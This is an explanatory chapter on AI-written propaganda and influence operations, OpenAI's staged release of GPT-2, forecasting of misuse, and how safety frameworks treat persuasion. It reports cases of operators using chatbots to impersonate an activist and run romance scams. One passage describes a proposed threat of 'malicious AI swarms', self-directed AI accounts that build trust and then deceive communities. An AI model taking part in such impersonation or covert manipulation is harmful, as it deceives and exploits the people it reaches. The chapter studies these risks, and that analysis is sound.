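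Social media feeds lie between those extremes, and the Rybar tweets suggest that followers matter a lot. In other places, such as public consultations, anyone can comment without a following, which is why Max Weiss's GPT-2 comments could outnumber all the others on Idaho's Medicaid proposal. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy also warn that mass-produced falsehoods may end up in the training data of language models. A website without human readers could then still influence what a chatbot tells people.

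### Elections in 2024 and after

A record number of elections took place in 2024, and many people expected AI to disrupt them. Afterwards, Meta concluded that the risks "did not materialize in a significant way" on its platforms. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, counted 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and found no clear evidence that the content had changed the results.

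Sadek and Fulde-Hardy report that OpenAI's ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of American politicians in the month before that year's US election, and that Meta's image generator rejected 590,000 such requests. Nobody knows how many came from people who meant to deceive. Anthropic found that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of Claude's use, rising to just over 1% in the final weeks. None of these figures shows how much machine-written text voters saw.

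The pattern for AI content was similar in later elections. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, a pro-Russian campaign called Operation Undercut spread AI-generated cartoons and videos that accused President Maia Sandu and her party of corruption. Graphika saw almost no engagement outside the campaign's own network, and the party kept its majority.

In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence agencies described a TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, the surprise winner. Their account focused on distribution through thousands of coordinated accounts and paid influencers, and better machine writing was not central to it. Nobody has established how many votes the campaign moved.

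Researchers still debate the political effect of the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign, the best known from before modern language models. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that about 400 people at the agency published almost 1,000 items a week at their peak and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. In a 2023 study of American Twitter users, Gregory Eady and colleagues found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the agency's posts, and found no meaningful link between seeing those posts and changes in people's attitudes or votes.

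Small effects would be almost impossible to detect. If a campaign reached 5% of voters and persuaded 2% of them to switch from one candidate to the other, it would change one vote in 1,000 and shift the gap between the candidates by 0.2 percentage points. That could decide a very close election, but a poll of 10,000 people couldn't detect it because the poll's margin of error is about one point. The evidence from elections is therefore much stronger against large effects of AI-written text than against small ones.

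### Accounts that build their own audience

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Daniel Schroeder and colleagues challenged the bottleneck argument's assumption that better AI leaves distribution unchanged. They define a swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards a common goal and adapt to people's responses, with little human supervision.

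Such accounts could join online communities, talk about ordinary subjects and gain followers over months before they push a message. They could also support one another while appearing unconnected. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, so this could make a fringe opinion look popular. A model that writes and converses well could therefore build the trust and following that Simon and colleagues considered scarce.

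This kind of use demands much more reliability than a single post does. If each reply had a 1% chance of exposing an account as machine-run, only about 5% of accounts would remain undiscovered after 300 replies. If the chance were 0.1%, about 74% would. A reader judging one reply would hardly notice the difference between models with these two exposure rates.

Deception through one-to-one conversation does not need a large audience. Anthropic found an operation that had copied a real activist's Telegram account, and linked the operation to the exiled Iranian opposition group People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's posts to learn his style, then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also sent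 a fabricated news headline to more than 30 of the contacts at once.

Here the operators took over an identity that people already trusted, so they did not have to win that trust themselves. Templates and earlier text generators also could not have convincingly imitated one person in live conversation. But Anthropic could not confirm how much real engagement the wider network attracted, and rated it only 2.

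Romance scams give some idea of how well such conversations work, because their operators record what they earn. OpenAI banned a network in Cambodia that used an AI chatbot to pose as a flirtatious receptionist for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. Human workers then took over and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the men to pay. The scammers' own records suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. They still had to pay for advertisements to reach many of their victims.

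There is much less evidence that AI accounts can gain a large following by themselves. One person automated much of the Bangladeshi campaign with 29 Claude accounts and two scripts. The first script produced 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image prompts at a time, and the second scheduled the finished videos on YouTube up to a month ahead. The operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake", but Anthropic found no sign that the videos had spread beyond the channels that posted them. In the Chinese campaign about tariffs and technology, many of the accounts that amplified the posts had few or no followers, and X appears to have suspended them.

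### Successes that go uncounted

All these findings come from campaigns that somebody discovered. Suppose ten of 100 campaigns succeed, and investigators find half of the failures but only one in ten of the successes. They would find 45 failures and one success, and report a success rate of about 2% when the true rate is 10%.

AI companies have a particularly narrow view because they see only how their own models are used. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement once asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports also described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers. OpenAI learned of this effort only because the user had ChatGPT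 edit the reports.

The companies also have their own interests. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI, which is raising money to build data centres, is not neutral when it reports on Chinese posts opposing them. But OpenAI did not say the posts had created American opposition to data centres, and it found no evidence that they had spread much beyond the campaign itself.

Success can make a mass campaign more likely to be discovered, because a false story that many people repeat attracts journalists and fact-checkers, while a private conversation does not. Members of Congress repeated DC Weekly's yacht story, and the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed the site in December 2023. In another operation that Anthropic found, an actor linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the United Nations Human Rights Council as if they were independent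 witnesses. Anthropic could not tell whether they delivered it. The testimony was meant for a few diplomats and officials, so a count of views or followers would show almost nothing even if it had changed their minds.

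## Releasing GPT-2 in stages, and what it tested

When OpenAI was deciding how to release GPT-2 in February 2019, there were no AI-assisted misinformation campaigns to study, and nobody had measured whether readers believed the model's text or how well software could detect it. OpenAI published the model in four sizes over nine months, partly so that it and others could test both before the largest one became public.

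### Four sizes in nine months

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and withheld three larger ones along with the training data and training code. Its evidence for the risk came mainly from staff who had tried the model. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, describes how a senior employee generated fake news about Brexit on a laptop in an airport. Colleagues who saw the samples were alarmed that some were good on the first try.

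A blog post by Google researchers also influenced the timing. It listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a similar model, and OpenAI wanted to draw attention to the risks before others published such models in the usual way. OpenAI said it was not sure the decision was right, called it an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months.

In May, OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter model and began to call its approach staged release, which meant releasing a family of models gradually so that people could study each one before the next appeared. It judged that this model was riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the largest, and that many groups could already train something similar. It also considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, how much human work that took, and the demand for beneficial uses.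 It did not explain how it weighed these factors.

When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model on 20 August, it had results from outside researchers. In a Cornell survey, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's stories credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Zellers and colleagues had found that readers trusted GROVER's propaganda more than human-written propaganda. These results made OpenAI "generally more cautious" about releasing language models.

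Detectors in OpenAI's research were right a little over 90% of the time, but OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. Such high accuracy matters because most text online comes from people. Suppose machines write 10,000 of a million posts. A detector that is 95% accurate on both kinds catches 9,500 of them but also flags 49,500 human posts, so about five out of six posts it flags were written by people. At 99.9% accuracy, it catches 9,990 and wrongly flags 990.

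OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model anyway. By then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It planned to publish the largest version within a few months. It said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change that plan, but did not say what finding would be enough.

The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, followed on 5 November. OpenAI said it released the model mainly because readers had found the full model's stories only slightly more credible than the previous model's, there was no strong evidence of misuse, and publication would help others build detectors. Other developers had published larger models since August, but OpenAI finished its plan so that the field would have one complete example of a staged release.

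### Watching for misuse

Solaiman and colleagues divided possible misusers into three tiers. The lowest consists of people with few skills or resources, who may be motivated by ideology or just curiosity. The middle tier consists of competent programmers who could build a malicious product, such as a web spam tool. The highest consists of what security specialists call advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, often working for a government.

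OpenAI looked for signs of misuse in public online forums. It found people in the lowest tier discussing misuse, mostly after press coverage of the February announcement, but they seemed to know little about machine learning. Some of the discussion was about spam and phishing. OpenAI found no code or instructions for misuse and no actual cases of it.

That is reasonable evidence about amateurs, who tend to talk in public, but weak evidence about governments, which do not. If ten operations were under way and monitoring had a 10% chance of detecting each, there would still be a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of detecting none.

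In November 2019 OpenAI reported no instances of misuse, which left out at least one real use of GPT-2. Max Weiss had submitted his 1,001 GPT-2 comments to the Idaho consultation a month earlier. OpenAI may not have known about the comments, or may not have counted them because they were a demonstration that Weiss admitted to. Someone who meant harm could have done the same thing without admitting it.

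The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism tested what an extremist group could do with GPT-2. Its researchers fine-tuned the model on writing from four ideologies and produced synthetic propaganda for each: white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. The work shows that the technical barrier was low, but not that any group wanted such a tool or that its output would win recruits.

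Fine-tuning also limits what a developer can learn by testing its own model. Anyone who downloads the weights (the model's parameters) can train the model further, so results from testing the original may not apply to the version that does harm. OpenAI found, for example, that fine-tuning made GPT-2's text harder to detect.

### How quickly others caught up

Holding back a model delays misuse only until someone else publishes an equivalent. Shevlane traced several attempts in 2019.

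| Month | Developer | Largest model | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI (GROVER) | 1.5 billion | Training code and smaller models; the largest went to researchers on request, then to everyone in September |
| June | Connor Leahy, a student in Munich | 1.5 billion | Code and smaller models |
| August | NVIDIA, a chip maker | 8.3 billion | Training code only |
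| August | Students at Brown University | 1.5 billion | The full model |
| September | Salesforce, a software company | 1.6 billion | The full model |

Leahy had not worked with this kind of model before. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that the project took him about 200 hours. Google gave him free computing, which he later valued at around $43,000. He announced that he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

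Two people tried to talk Leahy out of releasing his copy of GPT-2. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, described how propagandists might use the model, which worried Leahy but did not change his mind. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that later systems might be far more dangerous. Developers should therefore be able to hold back a system they were unsure about without others undermining them, the researcher argued. This convinced Leahy to keep the model private. His copy turned out to be much weaker than the original, and in *Addendum* he admitted to several beginner's mistakes in evaluating it.

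The first public model comparable to the largest GPT-2 appeared two days after OpenAI's August release. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience in language modelling had matched GPT-2's perplexity on most test sets. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which covers one training run. The students told Shevlane that they had used about $500,000 of donated computing on ten runs, and that the first run produced the best model.

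Google had donated that computing too. According to one of the students, it wanted researchers to publish work that showed off its chips. NVIDIA had a similar reason to publish code for training large models on its hardware. Companies that sell computing power gain when more people can train such models, regardless of what the original developer wants.

Salesforce's model may have been more useful to propagandists than GPT-2, because users could choose the style of the text, including one that imitated posts on a conspiracy forum. Salesforce asked people not to use the model to promote violence or hate, but acknowledged that the request had no legal force.

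Other companies waited for OpenAI. Hugging Face, which had trained its own version of GPT-2, promised not to release a bigger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs also held back, although it thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success that kept a comparable model from malicious users for about four to seven months.

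### Did a small gain make the last step safe?

OpenAI's most specific argument for the final release was that the largest model scored only 0.19 points higher than the second-largest on the ten-point credibility index. Comparing these two models made sense because the smaller one was already public, so the decision could affect only the extra harm from the larger one.

However, the measurement's margin of error was about 0.4, which is too large to support a strong conclusion. All the stories also continued the same news article, and a model might improve little on one familiar story but a great deal on other subjects.

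OpenAI had not said beforehand how large a gain would stop the release. Suppose it had promised in February to publish the largest model only if it could be confident that the gain was below 0.5. With 200 readers per model, the margin of error was about 0.4, so the measured gain of 0.19 would have failed that test. With 800 readers per model, the margin would have been about 0.2, and the same gain would have passed. Without such a rule, nobody can say whether a gain of 0.4 would have changed the decision.

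Comparing each model only with the one before it is also risky, because small gains add up. If a developer accepts any gain below 0.5 points, five successive models could each gain 0.4 points and pass, for a total gain of 2 points. A limit on the total gain would prevent this.

Credibility is also only one of the things an operator needs. For instance, the readers did not judge whether a story argued for the operator's chosen side. If the largest model had raised the share of usable drafts from 40% to 60%, each usable post would have cost about a third less, even if readers found the finished posts no more credible. The survey also could not measure whether anyone would act on a story or how many people would see it.

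The release may still have been reasonable, because by November anyone could download a comparable model and withholding GPT-2 would have protected little. This argument depends on what others had published, so it would hold even if the gain in credibility had been large.

### When a threshold lies between two stages

If risk rises smoothly with fluency, a developer can extrapolate from the small models to the next one. Extrapolation fails if risk jumps at a threshold the small models haven't reached. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first three releases lead to 10, 11 and 12 incidents of misuse a month. The fourth model is the first to write well enough for operators to stop checking its drafts, and incidents jump to 200. A developer extrapolating from the first three releases would have expected about 13.

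The developer can prepare by adding a stage or by making access reversible. Suppose an intermediate model would have caused 60 incidents a month, and the developer always needs two months to notice a problem. If the developer has released the model through its own servers, it withdraws access after those two months and incidents return to 12 a month.

| What the developer releases | Incidents over two years |
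|---|---|
| Weights of the fourth model | 4,800 |
| Server access to the fourth model, withdrawn after two months | 664 |
| Weights of the intermediate model, then nothing larger | 1,440 |
| Server access to the intermediate model, withdrawn after two months | 384 |

The extra stage helps here because harm rises steeply over a range of model sizes, and one stage falls inside that range. If harm jumped at a single model size, some release would have to cross it however close together the stages were, and only access that could be withdrawn would limit the damage.

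A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. The weights are a file of numbers, about 6 gigabytes for the largest GPT-2, and anyone who has a copy can duplicate it and run it on a private computer, even if the developer deletes the original. With hosted access, users send text to the developer's servers and receive the model's output but never the file, so the developer can close an account, add a filter or shut the model down. Text already generated stays in circulation, however, and determined users can move to a similar model if one is available to download.

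Each GPT-2 model had only two to three times as many parameters as the one before, and the releases were only about three months apart. If operators need a year to build a new tool into their work, little misuse will appear during a three-month stage, even if a great deal comes later. The sharp rise in machine-written articles on misinformation sites, for example, came more than two years after GPT-3 could write convincing news.

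### The dispute over withholding

Many AI researchers took the February announcement as publicity. GPT-2 used familiar methods on a larger scale, and one critic pointed out that it had lowered the record perplexity on a large Wikipedia test set by only 0.8. "So it's dangerous now," the critic tweeted. On WikiText-2, however, GPT-2 had cut the record by more than half. Shevlane explains that the suspicion was hard to avoid because a laboratory that says its model is unusually dangerous also implies that the model is unusually good.

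Other critics thought that secrecy would hurt defenders most. Rowan Zellers, who led the work on GROVER, told Shevlane that the biggest danger was not releasing such models, because researchers could not prepare for attacks that used models they had never studied. OpenAI named only four outside research groups as partners, and some researchers complained that journalists had tried GPT-2 before they could. *How to Share Dangerous AI* adds that nobody could replicate the results without the code and training details, but suggests that staged release might help defenders stay ahead.

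Critics also said that withholding the model was pointless because others would soon copy it. One professor at New York University thought that a single person with enough computing power could do it in a month or two. That was too optimistic, since Leahy's attempt fell short and the Brown students published their copy after six months. But the students needed no special expertise, so the delay could never have been long. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), on the website of the teaching organisation fast.ai, set out a case for release because that side had received little careful attention. It left open whether OpenAI should have published the model.

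Defenders argued that even a short delay was worthwhile. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* rejected comparisons with Photoshop, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, who had run the credibility surveys, approved of the delay because it left time to monitor the model's use and add safeguards.

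Researchers used the time to produce the surveys, the Middlebury models and better detectors. Their work helped OpenAI understand the problem better, but much of what they found was discouraging. Readers believed the text, and the detectors were not accurate enough to be a reliable defence on their own.

The case for building norms has held up better. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the decision was partly symbolic, since the field would need to be ready to hold back models when it really mattered. Over the next year, Google and Microsoft withheld chatbots or language models, partly because of the risks. The same employee said NVIDIA kept its largest model private to avoid bad publicity. These examples suggest OpenAI had changed what companies expected to be criticised for, though companies also have commercial reasons to keep models private.

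### From model sizes to user access

In June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through its own servers instead of releasing successively larger versions, as it had with GPT-2. Access was limited to a small group at first and widened over the following year and a half. The largest GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, a far bigger jump than any between GPT-2's stages. But OpenAI could monitor how people used the model and withdraw access. Shevlane concludes that hosting the model gave OpenAI more responsibility for its effects on society than staged release had.

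Sharing weights with selected people proved harder to control. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted the files publicly. Meta published the weights of its next models openly, and Mistral in France and several Chinese developers did the same with theirs. A developer that restricted its own model could no longer stop people from using the open ones.

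In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before releasing them, it fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking, and judged that even this version fell short of its threshold for high risk. The Middlebury researchers had used the same basic method in 2019, when they trained GPT-2 to do what an attacker might want. This time OpenAI did the work itself before release, and it worried more about weapons and cyberattacks than about fluent text.

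Developers have also restricted AI systems over risks unrelated to generated text. In 2019 Facebook withheld Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players, because people could have used it to cheat online. The stakes were higher in April 2026, when Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair important programs before attackers had a comparable tool. The staged release of GPT-2 was also meant to give others time to prepare, but its partners had no equivalent of a software fix to protect readers from persuasive text.

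Developers therefore kept several parts of the GPT-2 method, including early access for outside partners, deliberate attempts to misuse the model, and wider access in steps. They mostly stopped publishing ever larger versions of one model to see what happened. Each step now usually adds users or removes restrictions, and a developer can reverse it.

By May 2024, a programmer could reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2 in 90 minutes for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). Jack Clark later looked back on the decision to release GPT-2 in stages and compared forecasting AI risks to trading shares, where an investor can be right about what will happen and still lose money by being wrong about when (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Clark warned that this becomes a serious problem when people use risks they have only imagined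 to justify policy in the present.

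## Forecasting misuse and setting capability thresholds

Developers can very accurately predict a future language model's cross-entropy loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts each token of real text, on average. They are much worse at predicting what the model will be able to do, and worse still at predicting how people will misuse it.

### What scaling laws predict

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, describe how loss falls along a smooth curve as developers increase a model's size, its training data and the computation used in training. If C is the amount of computation, the curve is roughly

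loss = a × C^(−b)

Developers estimate the constants a and b from small models. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the loss by about 0.89. If one model has a loss of 3.00, a model with ten times the computation would have a loss of 2.67, and one with a hundred times would have a loss of 2.38. The loss cannot fall below the entropy of the text, so the curve must eventually flatten.

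In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

Lower loss tends to bring better performance on many tasks, but only on average. Gopher, a language model from Google DeepMind, scored under 30% on a broad multiple-choice test at every size below 6 billion parameters, where guessing would score 25%. The version with 280 billion parameters scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can write, so performance on it can change quickly while the average changes slowly.

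A developer may also not know which tasks to test. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found ways to make it discuss any subject. Someone who tested only its role-playing would have missed most of what it could do.

Misuse depends on people's choices as well as the model's abilities. Even a perfect forecast of GPT-3's loss would not have been enough to predict when people would start filling misinformation sites with machine-written articles.

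### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper lists dozens of tasks on which models scored close to chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the improvement.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model writes a 50-token message and gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others. It gets the whole message right with probability q⁵⁰.

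| Chance that each token is right (q) | Average errors per message | Messages with no errors | Messages with at most two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% | 54% |
| 98% | 1 | 36% | 92% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% | 99% |

When q rises from 95% to 99%, the average number of errors falls by only two, but the share of perfect messages rises from 8% to 61%. Whether progress looks steady or sudden therefore depends on whether a researcher counts errors or perfect messages.

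GPT-3's sudden gain in three-digit addition shows the same effect. The model scored under 1% below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If every answer had four digits and the model got each one right independently, those scores would correspond to under 32%, about 53% and about 95% of digits correct. Accuracy per digit would then rise no more with each doubling in model size at the larger sizes than at the smaller ones.

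Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the correct option first. The researchers did not claim that a language model can never gain an ability suddenly.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. They agreed that exact matching can hide gradual progress, but doubted that it explained everything, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which require no long answer. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues plotted test scores against loss instead of model size. Even under smoother scoring rules, models stayed near chance on some tests until their loss fell below a certain level. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025)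 suggests that researchers could prepare for new abilities in advance if they could reliably find such "loss thresholds".

For misuse, the right scoring rule depends on what the operator needs. In the earlier cost example, a model became cheaper than human writers once about 22% of its drafts were usable. An operator who accepts only perfect 50-token messages reaches that point when q is about 97%, while one who tolerates up to two errors reaches it at about 92%. A smoother score would help a forecaster predict either point, but the operator would still have the same reason to switch to the model.

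The model of independent errors fits addition better than propaganda. Unlike a sum, which has one right answer, a political message can continue in many acceptable ways, and one mistake in it often leads to another.

### What OpenAI expected in 2019

People have since used language models for all the deceptive purposes that OpenAI listed when it announced GPT-2, or for close equivalents. But OpenAI said only that people could use the technology in these ways and gave no date, number of cases or probability, so no outcome could have proved it wrong.

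The list was mostly premature as a warning about GPT-2 itself. Max Weiss's comments to the Idaho consultation showed that one kind of deception was already practical, but the documented campaigns came years later and used more capable models.

Solaiman and colleagues made more useful predictions later in 2019. They expected language models to move onto personal devices, text to become easier to control, tools to become easier to use, and researchers to do more work on the risks. All four happened. By 2025 Olejnik could run propaganda characters on ordinary computers, and people could use plain language to ask a chat model for a false story. Solaiman and colleagues did not predict how much harm the technology would do.

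In its 2018 charter, which it quoted when it announced GPT-2, OpenAI also predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce how much research it published. It released no open-weight language model between GPT-2 and gpt-oss in August 2025, so the prediction was right about what happened. It is less clear that safety was the main reason, since OpenAI was also selling access to its models.

### The 2023 forecasts

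The most detailed early forecast was *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, published in January 2023 by researchers at Georgetown University, the Stanford Internet Observatory and OpenAI. It drew on an October 2021 workshop with 30 experts and described likely changes to actors (who runs a campaign), behaviours (how they run it) and content (what they publish).

| Area | Expected change | What followed | Verdict |
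|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | More propagandists, of more kinds | One person automated much of the campaign in Bangladesh | Plausible, but nobody has a consistent count |
| Actors | Firms for hire become more important | In 2024 OpenAI banned accounts linked to Stoic, an Israeli marketing firm | Too vague to judge |
| Behaviours | Campaigns grow in scale | DC Weekly's output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level | Supported for individual campaigns |
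| Behaviours | Existing tactics become cheaper | Operators translated and rewrote articles with models | Partly supported |
| Behaviours | New tactics, such as live chat with targets | Operators used Claude to impersonate an activist on Telegram | Supported |
| Content | Messages become more persuasive | DC Weekly's rewritten articles persuaded readers about as well as its copied ones | Not shown |
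| Content | Propaganda becomes harder to discover | Campaigns copied less text but left prompts and model notes in their articles | Mixed |

The researchers specifically expected models to make propaganda more persuasive when the propagandists knew little about their audience's language or culture. DC Weekly is a poor test of that prediction because it had previously copied many of its articles from American writers. A fairer test would compare a foreign operator's own English with text the same operator produced using a model.

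The prediction about discovery did not account for a new source of evidence, the requests that operators send to hosted models. OpenAI discovered one large Chinese effort through such requests. Operators who run models on their own computers avoid this kind of detection, so investigators may now find the less careful campaigns more often.

Some of the report's conditional statements are easier to judge than its main list. One was that if easy-to-use text generators spread, machine-written text would probably appear in influence operations earlier and more widely. The researchers pointed to fake profile pictures, which had become common in such operations after websites began generating them for any visitor. ChatGPT came out two months before the report. The surge in machine-written articles that Hanley and Durumeric found on misinformation sites fits the prediction but is not direct proof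 of it, because many of those sites exist to sell advertising.

Another prediction was that operators might see diminishing returns from investing in better long-form writing if most campaigns relied on large amounts of short content to reach people with little attention to spare. The campaigns that OpenAI and Anthropic later described fit this prediction, since they often produced short posts that reached a tiny audience. However, companies built better models for other reasons, so operators benefited without paying for their development.

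The report also described an experiment that tested a forecast about public officials. Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators. GPT-3 wrote half and students wrote the rest. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often on some topics, with no detectable difference on others. This supports the claim that machine-written messages could pass as letters from constituents, but it does not show that anyone has used them to change a legislator's vote.

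The researchers said their projections were "not intended as explicit forecasts", so it would be unfair to treat every "may" as a failed prediction. A forecast needs an outcome, a date and a probability before others can score it. For example, someone in January 2023 might have given a 70% chance that at least half of the influence operations in Meta's public reports would use machine-written text by the end of 2025.

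The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The 70% forecast would score 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Over many forecasts, the scores would show whether someone could predict misuse better than by guessing, which a list of possible misuses cannot show.

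### How company and EU rules treat persuasion

To set capability thresholds, a developer uses forecasts of misuse to decide in advance which abilities would require stronger safeguards, then tests each model for them. Persuasion is hard to include because its effects are gradual and much of the harm depends on who uses the model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for severe risks from advanced models. The first version, a 2023 beta, graded persuasion from low to critical, along with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and a model's ability to act autonomously. At the medium level, a model's output was about as persuasive as typical human writing. At the critical level, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

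OpenAI tested GPT-4o under this version in 2024. The model's articles and chatbots were not more persuasive than professional human writing overall, but they were more persuasive in three of 12 comparisons. OpenAI rated the model's text as just inside the medium level.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the tracked categories to three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger counts only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

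Persuasive text does not easily meet those conditions. Researchers can measure changes in opinion, but usually not how many people are later harmed. Human propaganda already exists, and most campaigns work slowly enough for someone to respond. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of the risks from persuasion needed solutions across society. It said it would continue to prohibit political manipulation and investigate misuse.

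Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even a research category, a lower tier for risks that OpenAI does not formally track. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected in the same article that the new version of the framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, though operators can fine-tune a model for propaganda.

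The framework may change again. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting it. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied the framework and linked to the April 2025 version. It announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the critical level for cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind moved in the other direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected. The definition concerns changes over the course of a person's interactions with the model, so testing single articles would not be enough.

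The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also covers harmful manipulation, which it defines as attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Companies that sign the safety chapter have to assess this risk and set their own levels of acceptable risk. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess manipulation even though its own framework had stopped tracking persuasion.

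| Rule | Status of persuasion | What a developer would measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 beta | Tracked from low to critical | Opinion change compared with human writing |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Not tracked | No threshold test; misuse of accounts after release |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical level for harmful manipulation | Changes in belief and behaviour during conversations, and the likely harm |
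| EU code, July 2025 | One of four specified systemic risks | Persuasion, deception and targeting of large groups or decision-makers |

The safety chapter applies only to models that pose systemic risk, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, a sixtieth of the threshold. Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasiveness between one 7-billion-parameter model and the leading commercial models of early 2024. Training computation is easy to count, but it does not separate models that can write persuasive messages from those that cannot.

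These definitions also barely cover cost. A model that is as persuasive as a human writer might not raise concern in a test for unusual persuasiveness, yet it could cut an operator's writing costs by more than half. To assess that risk, a developer would measure how many drafts are usable and how long people take to check them.

### A limit set by perplexity

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a much broader kind of threshold. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may become. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can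 get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

The measure came from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier. He presented the company's internal results and argued that developers could use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that models began solving open mathematics problems when loss reached about 0.76. If those figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

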